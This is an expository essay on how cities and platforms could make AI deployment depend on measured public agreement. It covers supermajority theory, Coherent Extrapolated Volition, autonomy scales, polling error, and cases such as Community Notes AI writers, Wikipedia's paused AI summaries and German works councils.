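### Setting requirements before a system exists

Both sets of rules start from a list of finished options. Bachmann and colleagues start earlier, when people decide whether anyone should develop an AI system for a particular use. The decision could be a simple vote, or it could make permission depend on later test results, as with Bachmann and colleagues' filter for job applications. In the second case, people also have to choose what to measure and what result is good enough.

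Choosing a few measures from a long list resembles electing a committee, so voting methods that give proportional representation could ensure that some of the measures are ones a minority cares about. For the result required on each measure, Bachmann and colleagues suggest the median of what people would accept, which doesn't protect minorities. If 75 residents would accept an agent that wrongly refuses up to 5% of valid claims, and 25 claimants would accept only up to 1%, the median is 5%. An agent that wrongly refuses 4% would pass, although all 25 claimants find it unacceptable. Bachmann and colleagues know of no work on choosing the measures and the required results together.

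The approaches could work in sequence. Residents would first set requirements, and developers would build several systems that meet them. The approval-weighted veto core would then show which of those systems a united minority still has grounds to block.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder in the UK, supported the work of both Dong and Choo and their colleagues. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), an ARIA call for proposals, offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA wanted ways for representative groups to decide on safety specifications and acceptable levels of risk, including social choice mechanisms for differences that people can't reconcile. The wider £59 million programme aimed to build "gatekeepers", AI systems that check whether other AI systems meet such specifications.

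The web page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists six funded teams. One, led by Markus Brill, a co-author of Dong's paper, studies how to combine people's safety preferences.

ARIA had planned to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning in another part of the programme, but it has cancelled that part, which it describes as part of a "strategic pivot". The 2024 call had suggested that the funded teams' mathematical results could serve as specifications for training AI in that part, so that use is no longer planned. But the rules don't need a gatekeeper, because an ordinary computer can apply Dong and colleagues' rules to any reasonably short list of options. A city could therefore use them with its own survey.

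### Truthful answers and a fixed list

Dong and colleagues assume that people answer truthfully, and Choo and colleagues also set strategic answers aside. In practice, someone who finds an option acceptable may claim to reject it to help block it.

The rules also count everyone equally, whatever they have at stake. The city's 20,000 claimants make up 10% of its adults. Under the approval-weighted veto core, even if they all agreed, they could be sure of blocking only their least favorite of ten versions. A council that wants to give them more protection would have to give their answers more weight or ask only claimants.

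A sample may be too small to apply the rules with confidence. In the ten-version case, the result depends on whether united objectors make up more than about 23% of the population. If 25% of a sample of 1,000 object, the true figure could easily be from 22% to 28%.

The list of options matters just as much, because a group's veto depends on the share of listed versions that it prefers to the disputed one. Suppose the department that wants the agent adds an eleventh version, which all 25 objectors like even less than the disputed one. They now prefer seven of eleven versions to it, instead of seven of ten. For them to veto it, the approval-weighted rule would require 25/75 (about 0.33) to exceed 4/11 (about 0.36). It doesn't, so the disputed version receives consent although nobody has changed their mind about it.

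Objectors can also pad the list with versions they prefer. Dong and colleagues also allow for a continuous range of options, such as every error limit from 0% to 10%, which would make it harder to add near-copies. But someone still has to choose where the range ends, and computing the full set of permitted options within it remains an open problem. With an ordinary list, the city should let an independent body settle the entries before the survey and keep them the same each time, unless a new version is a serious candidate for use.

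## How much agreement to require, and for how much autonomy

The city's 60% threshold has so far been arbitrary. Veto rules for united minorities guarantee at most 50% approval, and the council may want more, so it still has to choose a number. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s about how large a majority to require, and their answers depend mostly on how much harm a wrong decision does and who suffers it.

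### Being outvoted and failing to agree

In "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule before knowing which proposals will come up. This person expects external costs, the harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes, which fall as the required majority rises and reach zero under unanimity. The person also expects decision costs, the time and effort of getting enough people to agree, which rise with the required majority, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule is the one that minimizes the sum of these two costs.

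Suppose that when a share *q* of the group must agree, the external cost is 100(1 − *q*) and the decision cost is 4/(1 − *q*).

| Required share | External cost | Decision cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| 60% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 80% | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 90% | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 95% | 5 | 80 | 85 |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the best threshold for agreement is 80%. It would be 60% if being outvoted did a quarter as much harm, and 90% if it did four times as much. Buchanan and Tullock similarly argue that the more a decision can hurt the losers, the larger the majority a rational person would want. They see nothing special about a simple majority, and think 51% is hardly preferable to 49%.

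Unanimity is hard to reach because each person can demand a lot in exchange for their consent, which everyone else needs. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, describes towns where any 20% of nearby property owners can block a change in how someone uses their land. Getting 80% of the owners to consent is much easier than getting all of them, because the change can go ahead without a stubborn owner's consent.

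In a survey, one anonymous respondent among 1,000 can't hold out for concessions, although an organised group might. *Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) models a committee that keeps voting until one of two options gets the required supermajority, where each delay leaves members worse off. In the model, power moved from the median member towards members with more extreme views. For the city, though, the main drawback of a high threshold is probably the months or years without an agent that would have helped people.

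Buchanan and Tullock's argument also depends on people not being able to predict which side they will be on. They say it has little relevance to a society with sharply divided groups, one of which has a clear advantage when people choose the rules. Housing-benefit claimants know they would suffer most from a bad agent, so they have reason to want a high bar, while residents who only pay for the caseworkers have reason to want a lower one. Each group can use the theory to work out which bar it should prefer, but the theory doesn't determine which group's bar the city should adopt.

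### The case for a simple majority

The political scientist Douglas Rae proposed in 1969 that simple majority rule gives people the best chance of getting their way, and Taylor (1969) proved it in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, explain that this holds when there are no factions, meaning that any two voters are as likely to vote against each other as together.

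In a group of five people who are each equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, independently of the others, each person gets their way 69% of the time if three votes are enough to pass a proposal. The figure falls to 62.5% if four votes are required, and to 53% if all five are. Raising the requirement from three votes to four increases how often opponents of a proposal get their way from 69% to 94%, but reduces it for supporters from 69% to 31%, so supporters lose more than opponents gain.

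This calculation treats both disappointments as equally bad. Suppose instead that having an agent you reject is *k* times as bad as missing one you accept. If a share *s* of residents accept the agent, running it costs the objectors *k*(1 − *s*) in total and refusing it costs the supporters *s*. Running it does less harm when

*s* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

The right bar is therefore 50% when *k* is 1, 60% when *k* is 1.5, 80% when *k* is 4 and 90% when *k* is 9. The city's 60% suits a council that thinks an unwanted agent is 1.5 times as bad as a missed one. The council may find it easier to argue about that ratio than about a percentage, though it would still have to assume that one person's loss can offset another's.

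Factions undermine the result. If the north and south of Splitham voted as opposing blocs on every proposal, northerners would always win. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) similarly finds that majority rule is best in many settings, but that other rules can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. Requiring a larger majority protects Splitham's south only crudely, since any large enough number of objectors can then block a proposal, whether or not they vote as a bloc.

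### Where 64% comes from

The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff derived a specific figure by studying how to prevent voting cycles. In Condorcet's paradox with three options, each option beats the next with two-thirds of the votes, and the last beats the first by the same margin. Requiring more than two-thirds to replace the current option would stop this cycle. But MacIver (2017) points out that with *N* options the majorities in a cycle can be as large as 1 − 1/*N*, so no fixed threshold short of unanimity prevents every cycle. For example, ten versions of the agent could each lose to another by 90% to 10%.

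*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) showed that a 64% majority is enough when people's attitudes are similar enough. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) proved under weaker conditions that no other option can get 64% of the votes against the average voter's favourite.

The reason is geometric. Each resident is a point on a map whose axes are how strict the agent should be and how often caseworkers should check it, and each prefers the option closer to their own point. When a rival challenges the option at the average position, the rival's supporters all lie on its side of a straight line midway between the two. If the residents form a single cluster that thins out smoothly, a line through the average position can leave at most 1 − 1/*e* of them on one side, or about 63.2% (*e* is about 2.718). The midway line is closer to the rival than that line is,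 so the rival's share can't be any larger.

The condition fails when people split into two opposed camps, as in Splitham. The result also concerns votes between options, whereas the city is asking whether one option is acceptable. So the city has no particular reason to set its threshold at 64%. A 64% rule would be useful if the council let residents vote on replacing one version of the agent with another and wanted to avoid endless replacements.

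### The bias towards the status quo

Suppose 58% of residents accept the agent and only 45% accept the caseworkers' current service. Under the 60% rule, the caseworkers stay, even though they fall further short of 60% than the agent does. The philosopher Brian Barry made this objection to supermajority rules in 1965, as Goodin and List recount.

To be even-handed, the council could require 60% agreement for every arrangement, including the caseworkers. In this example, nothing would pass, so the city would still need a fallback. Goodin and List prove that no rule for choosing between two options can meet all three of these conditions: giving minorities a veto, treating the options alike, and avoiding a tie whenever one option has more votes. An agreement condition gives up equal treatment of the options.

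Leaving the matter open also favors some people over others. Rae challenged anyone who disagreed to explain to a pregnant woman how a decision on the legality of abortion could be postponed. In Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary elections, a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters. Low turnout left many seats empty, which in effect helped the Communist Party and the old ruling elite. A city that counts every unanswered survey as a refusal would give the caseworkers a similar advantage.

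People harmed by the absence of an AI system have no veto. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 4% of 10,000 valid claims a year, and the agent would wrongly refuse 2%. Keeping the caseworkers means 200 more wrong refusals a year, but the families refused can't block the decision to keep them. They may not know that the agent would have decided differently. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock do count such losses, treating the failure to take joint action that would benefit people as a cost.

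Defenders of a high bar can reply that some mistakes last longer than others. A city that wrongly keeps its caseworkers can survey residents again in six months, but another survey won't undo permanent damage from a system it wrongly deployed. Permanence makes deploying an unwanted system worse relative to missing a wanted one, which raises *k* and therefore the bar. Constitutional amendments are a parallel, which *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) mentions as a case where one might want change to require overwhelming support.

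This reply fails when waiting also does permanent harm. A family that loses its home after a caseworker's mistake gains little from a new survey six months later. The reply also fails when the city can easily withdraw the system. If the caseworkers are still there and the city can pay wrongly refused claims later, a high bar mostly delays finding out how well the agent works. Finally, it fails when refusal doesn't preserve the present situation, for example because caseworkers are retiring faster than the city can replace them. The case for a high bar is much stronger if the city plans to dismiss its caseworkers, since it couldn't then quickly return to the old system.

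### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

If the amount of agreement required should depend on the possible harm, it makes little sense to require the same amount for every use. A graded condition requires more agreement as a system gains more power to act. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), contains the earliest detailed version for AI. It proposes giving a superintelligent AI the goal of acting on what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were".

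Yudkowsky's example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B. Working out a volition is harder when the question is bigger, and Yudkowsky uses three quantities to describe the difficulty:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. For instance, the best possible prediction might be that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
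- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Fred might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, and at long distance he would find the volition incomprehensible.

The AI would act where many people's volitions agree strongly and are neither muddled nor spread. Strength and clarity would count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

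Yudkowsky thinks the system should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Preventing something would take less consensus than steering humanity towards something specific. Distance, muddle and spread would weaken the case for a positive action faster than the case for a prohibition. Suppose our distant future selves would very probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

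Two days later, he demoted his proposed rules to possible features of a later system. He worried that they would make it too hard to get enough agreement to move beyond the programmers' first design, which is the status quo objection again.

Letting strong preferences outweigh numbers can also be dangerous. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, includes Thomas Cederborg's objection to a version in which people bargain and, if they can't agree, a randomly chosen person gets complete control. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The other 99% might then give up almost everything to avoid a 1% chance of hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this rules out random control as the starting point for bargaining.

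The biggest problem with making deployment conditional on extrapolated agreement is that nobody can observe it. The better-informed people who would agree don't exist, so an auditor can't poll them, and whoever runs the extrapolation could report any result they liked. Yudkowsky himself wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. He also considered a "Last Judge", someone who would look at the predicted outcome and accept or reject it. An auditor could at least observe that verdict, but it would be one person's agreement instead of humanity's.

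A city can measure rough counterparts of his three quantities. It could estimate spread by asking the same residents again a month later and counting how many answers changed. It could detect muddle by asking people whether they accept the agent and whether they would pay for caseworkers, since some will reject both. It could roughly estimate distance by comparing the results of an ordinary poll with those of a deliberative one. If answers shift a lot on any of these tests, a cautious council could require a larger majority before giving the agent more power.

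### Levels of autonomy and levels of public power

If the agreement required depends on how much autonomy an AI has, the condition needs a scale of autonomy. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without the involvement of its user, who in the benefits office is the caseworker. They treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, because a very capable agent can still be required to ask before every step.

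| Level | The user's role | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The caseworker asks for a summary of a tenancy file |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | The agent checks income while the caseworker interviews the claimant |
| 3 | Consultant: gives advice while the agent leads | The agent handles the claim and asks how to read an unusual lease |
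| 4 | Approver: steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs a signature | The caseworker signs each decision |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | The caseworker reads a log |

A city's rule would have to specify which autonomy scale it uses, because the same level number can mean different things on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one where the person and the AI collaborate as equals at level 3. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the agent already takes the lead at level 3.

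Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To test an agent, evaluators would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it fell short of the required accuracy, they would let a user approve or reject its actions, then let the user give advice, and so on until it met the standard. An agent given a new tool or working environment would need a new certificate. The proposal doesn't require public agreement, but a city could add it by requiring both a certificate and a certain share of public approval for each level.

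Ovadya, Redman and colleagues provide a scale for the public's side in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which Feng and Zhang co-wrote. Their Democracy Levels describe how much power an organisation has handed to a democratic process:

- **L0:** the organisation decides alone.
- **L1:** the process informs the organisation, which can ignore the result.
- **L2:** the process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance.
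- **L3:** the decision is binding.
- **L4:** a binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met.
- **L5:** democratic bodies also decide when and how to use such processes.

Amsterdam's Participation Council was at L1, because the city could continue after it objected. The fictional city's rule resembles L4, since a binding survey takes place on a fixed schedule whether or not the council wants one. The levels measure how much power people have, not how many of them must agree, so an L4 process could require 51% agreement or 90%. A high level also doesn't guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues place the rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts at L4, although the board was never meant to be democratically representative. They warn that giving more power to a process with uninformed or unrepresentative participants could bind an organisation to a bad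 decision.

### A graded rule for the benefits agent

The table below is only an illustration. The values of *k* are assumptions, and each approval share follows from *k*/(*k* + 1).

| Stage | What the agent does | Assumed *k* | Approval share required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | Suggests a decision, which a caseworker makes | 1 | 50% |
| Decide with approval | Drafts the decision, which a caseworker must sign | 1.5 | 60% |
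| Decide with appeal | Decides, but a claimant can have a caseworker decide again | 3 | 75% |
| Decide alone | Decides, with no review by a caseworker | 9 | 90% |

Suppose 92% of residents accept the agent as an adviser, 78% accept it if a caseworker must approve each decision, 61.5% accept it if its decisions can be appealed, and 20% accept it acting alone. The agent may then draft decisions for caseworkers to sign, but it may not decide claims itself. Under the original 60% rule, it could have decided claims, subject to appeal.

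On Feng and colleagues' scale, the last two stages both belong at level 5, because the caseworker has no part in the original decision in either. But the right to a new decision by a person may matter more to a claimant than anything else in the table. The scale doesn't capture this because it is based on the user's role, and the claimant isn't the user.

In practice, the second stage can also turn into the third. Feng and colleagues worry that users who have stopped paying attention will approve whatever the agent proposes. If caseworkers sign 500 drafts a day and never change one, the agent is deciding claims with only 60% approval. The auditor would need to check how often caseworkers disagree with the drafts, perhaps by inserting some with known errors.

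Autonomy is an imperfect guide to harm. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. But Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs one easy approval to do something dangerous is about as risky as one that needs none. They also acknowledge that a person's involvement could make the results worse on very complex tasks. A program that only advises caseworkers on whom to investigate for fraud might hurt more people than an agent that automatically grants undisputed claims. The council should therefore set *k* separately for each use and treat greater autonomy as one reason to raise it.

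### When a poll falls short by chance

Suppose that 62% of residents really do accept the agent, the threshold is 60%, and the city polls 1,000 people every week. The standard error, a measure of how far a poll typically lands from the truth, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 1.5 percentage points.

The threshold is only 1.3 standard errors below the true figure, so about 10% of polls will fall short of it. If the 52 polls in a year are independent, the chance that at least one falls short is 1 − 0.9<sup>52</sup>, or more than 99%. The city should expect about five false triggers a year, even though no resident has changed their mind. Polling every six months reduces that number, but the chance of at least one false trigger over five years is still above 60%.

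Real polls are often less precise than this. If the city's polls had the AI Policy Institute's margin of error of 4.2 points, about 17% of them would fall short.

A department can also get permission by chance when true support is too low. If true support is 58%, about one poll in ten will reach 60%. A department that could poll every week until it got a "yes" would almost certainly succeed within a year, so the council should limit how often anyone can poll.

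The city could require 60% support to start the agent but stop it only if a poll falls below 55%. If true support is 62%, the chance that any of a year's weekly polls would wrongly stop the agent is less than one in 5,000. Using two thresholds also prevents constant switching. The agent would start or stop at most about three times a year on average, whatever the level of true support, compared with about 26 times a year under a single 60% threshold if true support were exactly 60%.

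The drawback is that an agent whose support has fallen to 59% would probably keep running all year, so the rule slightly favors keeping an agent that is already in use. A council that regards 60% as the lowest acceptable level could set the thresholds at 65% to start and 60% to stop, but then an agent with 62% support would be subject to the same false triggers as before.

If the city pools four weekly polls and decides every four weeks, each decision rests on 4,000 answers and the standard error halves. With true support at 62%, a pooled result falls below the threshold about 0.5% of the time, so the chance of this happening at least once in a year's 13 decisions is about 6%. But averaging delays the response to real changes. If support dropped from 62% to 55% just before the last of the four polls, the average would be about 60.25%, and the agent could easily keep its permission for another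 four weeks.

A weekly poll below 60% could prompt a separate survey of 4,000 people, and the agent would lose permission only if that survey also came in below 60%. In a year when true support stayed at 62%, the city would need about five such surveys, and the chance of wrongly withdrawing the agent's permission would be about 2%. If support really fell to 58%, the weekly poll would come in below 60% about nine times in ten, and the larger survey would almost always confirm the drop.

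The second survey should reach people in a different way, for example by post instead of online. If the weekly poll regularly misses residents without internet access, averaging more of the same polls will reduce random error but won't correct the bias from leaving those residents out.

The council also has to decide whether the agent keeps working while the second survey is under way. For housing claims it probably can, because caseworkers can reopen the refusals made in those weeks. A system that could do permanent harm should stop until the result is in, even though most of those stops may turn out to be false alarms.

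## Systems that already run on measured agreement

The city's rule is imaginary, but four existing systems depend on people's agreement in a similar way. Three govern automated or AI systems, and the fourth, Lido, governs a pool of cryptocurrency.

| System | What people decide | Who counts | Measure and threshold | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Notes on X | Whether a note is helpful | Volunteers who rate notes | A score of at least 0.40, plus other tests | The post appears without the note |
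| Bots on Wikipedia | Whether a bot may do a task | Editors who join the discussion | Consensus, with no fixed number | The bot doesn't run |
| Works councils in Germany | Whether an employer may introduce a system, and on what terms | Employees, through an elected council | The council's agreement, or a conciliation board's decision | The system stays out of the workplace |
| Lido | Whether to object to a change | People who have deposited money | Share of deposits locked in objection: 1% delays the change and 10% halts it | The change can take effect after three days |

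### Community Notes

On the social network X, formerly Twitter, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

X began with majority rule. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, model the old rule as requiring 84% of a note's raters to mark it helpful. A large enough political camp could meet that requirement alone, and on 28 February 2022 X replaced the rule with a model that predicts each rating:

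predicted rating = *μ* + *i<sub>u</sub>* + *i<sub>n</sub>* + *f<sub>u</sub>* × *f<sub>n</sub>*

- *μ* is the global mean, which reflects how favourable ratings are in general.
- *i<sub>u</sub>* is the rater term, which is higher for people who rate generously.
- *i<sub>n</sub>* is the note term, the helpfulness that the other terms can't explain.
- *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* are viewpoint factors, which place the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

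X codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, then finds the values that bring the predictions closest to the real ratings. It derives the viewpoint factors entirely from who tends to rate alike, without asking anyone about their politics, but Li and Bakker (2026) write in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that negative values closely match left-leaning raters and positive values right-leaning ones.

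Suppose the global mean is 0.3, and Ana and Ben each have a rater term of 0.1. Ana's viewpoint factor is −0.7 and Ben's is +0.7.

| Note | Note term | Note's viewpoint factor | Ana's predicted rating | Ben's predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.49 = 0.99 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.49 = 0.01 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.07 = 0.83 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.07 = 0.97 |

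If 90 of 100 raters resembled Ana, note A would pass under majority rule, but its note term would stay low because its support comes from a shared viewpoint. Note B has a high note term because Ana and Ben both like it despite their opposite viewpoints.

The fitting procedure strengthens this effect by penalising large values, five times as heavily for the note term as for the viewpoint factors. The model therefore attributes approval to viewpoint where possible. Polis's product of group scores also discounts one-sided support, but X's model doesn't need to divide people into groups.

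*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) gives the current conditions for approving a note. The note term must be at least 0.40, the note's viewpoint factor must be between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note must pass further tests, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. Since late 2025, a second model has been able to approve notes that have fewer ratings. X locks a note's status two weeks after the note is written.

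The penalty also makes 0.40 a test of how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte shows that it works like adding about nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. Let *r* be the average amount by which a note's ratings exceed what the model would predict without the note term. With *k* ratings, the note passes if

*r* ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*).

To reach 0.40, a note's ratings must exceed the model's predictions by an average of about 0.76 if it has 10 ratings, but only 0.47 if it has 50. This protects against a few early enthusiasts, but a "helpful" rating can also lower a note's score. If the model predicted that a generous rater would give 0.7, a rating of 1 exceeds the prediction by only 0.3, which pulls a note at exactly 0.40 below the threshold. Under Dong and colleagues' threshold rules, by contrast, an option never loses permission because one more person accepts it.

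### How well Community Notes works

X showed about 11% of the notes that people and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Many of the others had too few ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 undecided notes that met every main condition except the 0.40 threshold, and found that a third would pass if they kept getting similar ratings.

Notes are also slow to appear. Bertani and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours between a post and its note, while half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a note cuts reposts by 45.7% once it appears, but by only 11.4% over the post's whole life. Most of the difference comes from the delay, so a system that waits for agreement can work well once it acts and still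 act too late to do much good.

The notes that pass seem to deserve publication. X sometimes shows notes to users at random, which reduces the bias from people choosing what to rate. Laprevotte found that 91% of these users' ratings of published notes were "helpful", counting only "helpful" and "unhelpful" ratings.

Laprevotte proposes approving a note when its evidence is at least as strong, on both sides of the viewpoint scale, as that of five notes X has already published. The note must also still meet this standard if one more person strongly objects. On past data, this rule would have added about 36,000 notes. For notes that X also published, approval would have come a median of 0.9 hours earlier. But only 86% of the random users' ratings of the added notes were "helpful", so the extra coverage would have lowered quality somewhat.

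Agreement often fades after a note appears. In Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs's *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which covers notes from 2022 to 2024, 30.2% of displayed notes later lost their helpful status. Ratings surged after a note was displayed. People with viewpoints similar to the writer's added support, while those with opposite viewpoints added more negative ratings. The city might see the same pattern if most residents first noticed the benefits agent after it started work, and a survey before the launch would then overestimate how long the agent's permission would last.

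The way X measures agreement may also have changed how raters behave. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the 2022 switch with the seven months after it. Raters became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Independent evaluators gave later notes higher scores on average, but they scored only 80 notes from each period, so the difference could easily be chance. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the platform may explain some of these results.

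### AI systems that need raters' approval

Since September 2025, AI systems have been able to propose notes too. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, describe how this works in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026). SpaceXAI also built the largest AI writer.

A new AI writer first has to pass automated checks on 50 trial notes, such as whether the links work and whether the notes are abusive. After that, raters' judgments determine how many notes it may submit. Its hit rate is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated not helpful, divided by the number of its notes that count. If 100 notes count, and 18 are helpful, 3 are not helpful and 79 are undecided, the hit rate is 15%.

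| Hit rate | Notes the AI writer may submit per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

An AI writer's daily note limit can't exceed five times its recent daily average, so one good week doesn't immediately lead to a very large number of notes. The limit falls to two a day if raters rejected at least eight of the writer's last ten notes that reached a verdict. This is a working example of a graded agreement condition, though approval lets the writer produce more notes without giving it more autonomy, since even a writer with a perfect record can't publish a note without raters' approval.

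AI writers' share of notes grew quickly under this rule. In their early months, eight AI accounts wrote between 5% and 10% of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's writer alone wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while its notes received 22% of all ratings. Other writers were still needed, since 30% of posts with a helpful note had no AI proposal.

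Comparisons between AI and human notes give mixed results. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) found that 14.1% of AI-written notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of human-written ones. But in a three-month field test by Li and Bakker, 13% of their own AI writer's notes were shown, compared with 18% of the notes people wrote on the same posts.

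Timing probably explains much of the AI writer's disadvantage in that test. It could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, and its notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes. When Li and Bakker used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Left-leaning and neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored the two almost the same.

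Letting people suggest changes to an AI draft didn't solve the shortage of ratings. On X's "collaborative notes", an AI model writes a draft and revises it in response to raters' suggestions. De and colleagues found that the drafts improved, but only 1.8% reached helpful status. Half of the drafts had five or fewer raters, and most people who rated a first version never rated the second.

Raters decide whether a note appears, but X doesn't ask them whether AI should write notes. Of the suggestions De and colleagues classified, 4.8% objected to AI's involvement, and the revised notes reflected only about 4% of those objections. The news site Indicator complains that X has handed a community project to "bots and the people who run them". Keith Coleman, who leads the product at X, answers that people clearly value the AI notes. The ratings support Coleman's claim, but someone can find an AI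 note helpful and still prefer that people write the notes.

### Wikipedia's bots and the summaries its editors stopped

Wikipedia's editors decide whether an automated system should do a job. Under English Wikipedia's bot policy, anyone who wants to run a bot must request approval for a defined task, such as repairing broken links. Other editors can comment, and a group of experienced volunteers usually orders a short trial before deciding. The operator needs new approval for a substantially different task, and an administrator can block a bot that malfunctions or exceeds its permission. An AI agent that edits without a person checking each change seems to need the same approval.

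Wikipedia measures agreement by consensus, which someone judges by weighing the arguments instead of counting votes. One editor who spots a serious fault can outweigh ten who merely like the idea. But an auditor couldn't calculate the result from a list of answers, so the rule depends heavily on trust in whoever judges the discussion.

In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, announced a test of AI summaries at the top of articles. Neowin's *Wikipedia suffers backlash from human editors over AI summaries, prompting feature pause* describes a two-week trial on the mobile site for readers who opted in, with summaries generated by Cohere's Aya model. Many editors objected on the discussion page, with comments such as "Yuck" and "strongest possible oppose". Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia Pulls Plug on AI Summaries After Editors Revolt* reports that the Foundation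 paused the project a day after announcing it.

404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash* quotes one editor who predicted "immediate and irreversible harm to our readers". Another told the Foundation that editors also have biases, but that many editors working together even them out, whereas a summary from a single model would not. The Foundation replied that it had wanted to make complex articles more accessible.

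No threshold required the Foundation to stop, so this was a consultation, and the Foundation chose to give way. It had good reason to, because Wikipedia depends on volunteers who could leave. But the summaries were meant for readers rather than editors. Readers who struggle with technical articles might have welcomed them, and the voluntary trial could have provided some evidence about that. Strong opposition is a poor guide to what everyone affected would accept when the group that decides is much easier to hear than the group that would benefit.

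### Works councils in Germany

German employees can elect a works council to represent them. The Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In practice this requirement covers most workplace software, because virtually every IT system collects data that the employer can link to a person, as GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection* (2025) explains. It would clearly cover an AI system that scores call-centre staff.

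If the two sides can't agree, either can take the matter to a conciliation board. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and settle on a neutral chair, who votes only if the others are deadlocked. The board's decision replaces the missing agreement, so neither side can prevent a settlement by holding out. The council can stop an employer from acting alone, but the board sometimes imposes a system on employees whose representatives rejected it.

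A works council's power over a system depends on whether the law covers that system. Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024) describes a 2024 Hamburg Labour Court case about an employer that had encouraged staff to use ChatGPT voluntarily through their web browsers and had issued guidelines for it. The group works council said that the employer needed its agreement, but the court rejected its claims. Employees used their own accounts, so the employer couldn't use ChatGPT to monitor them. The employer could well have needed the council's agreement if it had built the same model into a company system that logged each employee's questions.

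Employees may also care about risks that the law leaves out. In December 2024, the Hesse Regional Labour Court ruled on a conciliation board's decision about a new personnel management system. Simmons & Simmons' *No Enforceable Co-Determination Right in Data Protection Law* concludes from the case that works councils have no enforceable right to co-determine data protection. Yet according to GÖRG, employers and councils argue about data protection more than anything else.

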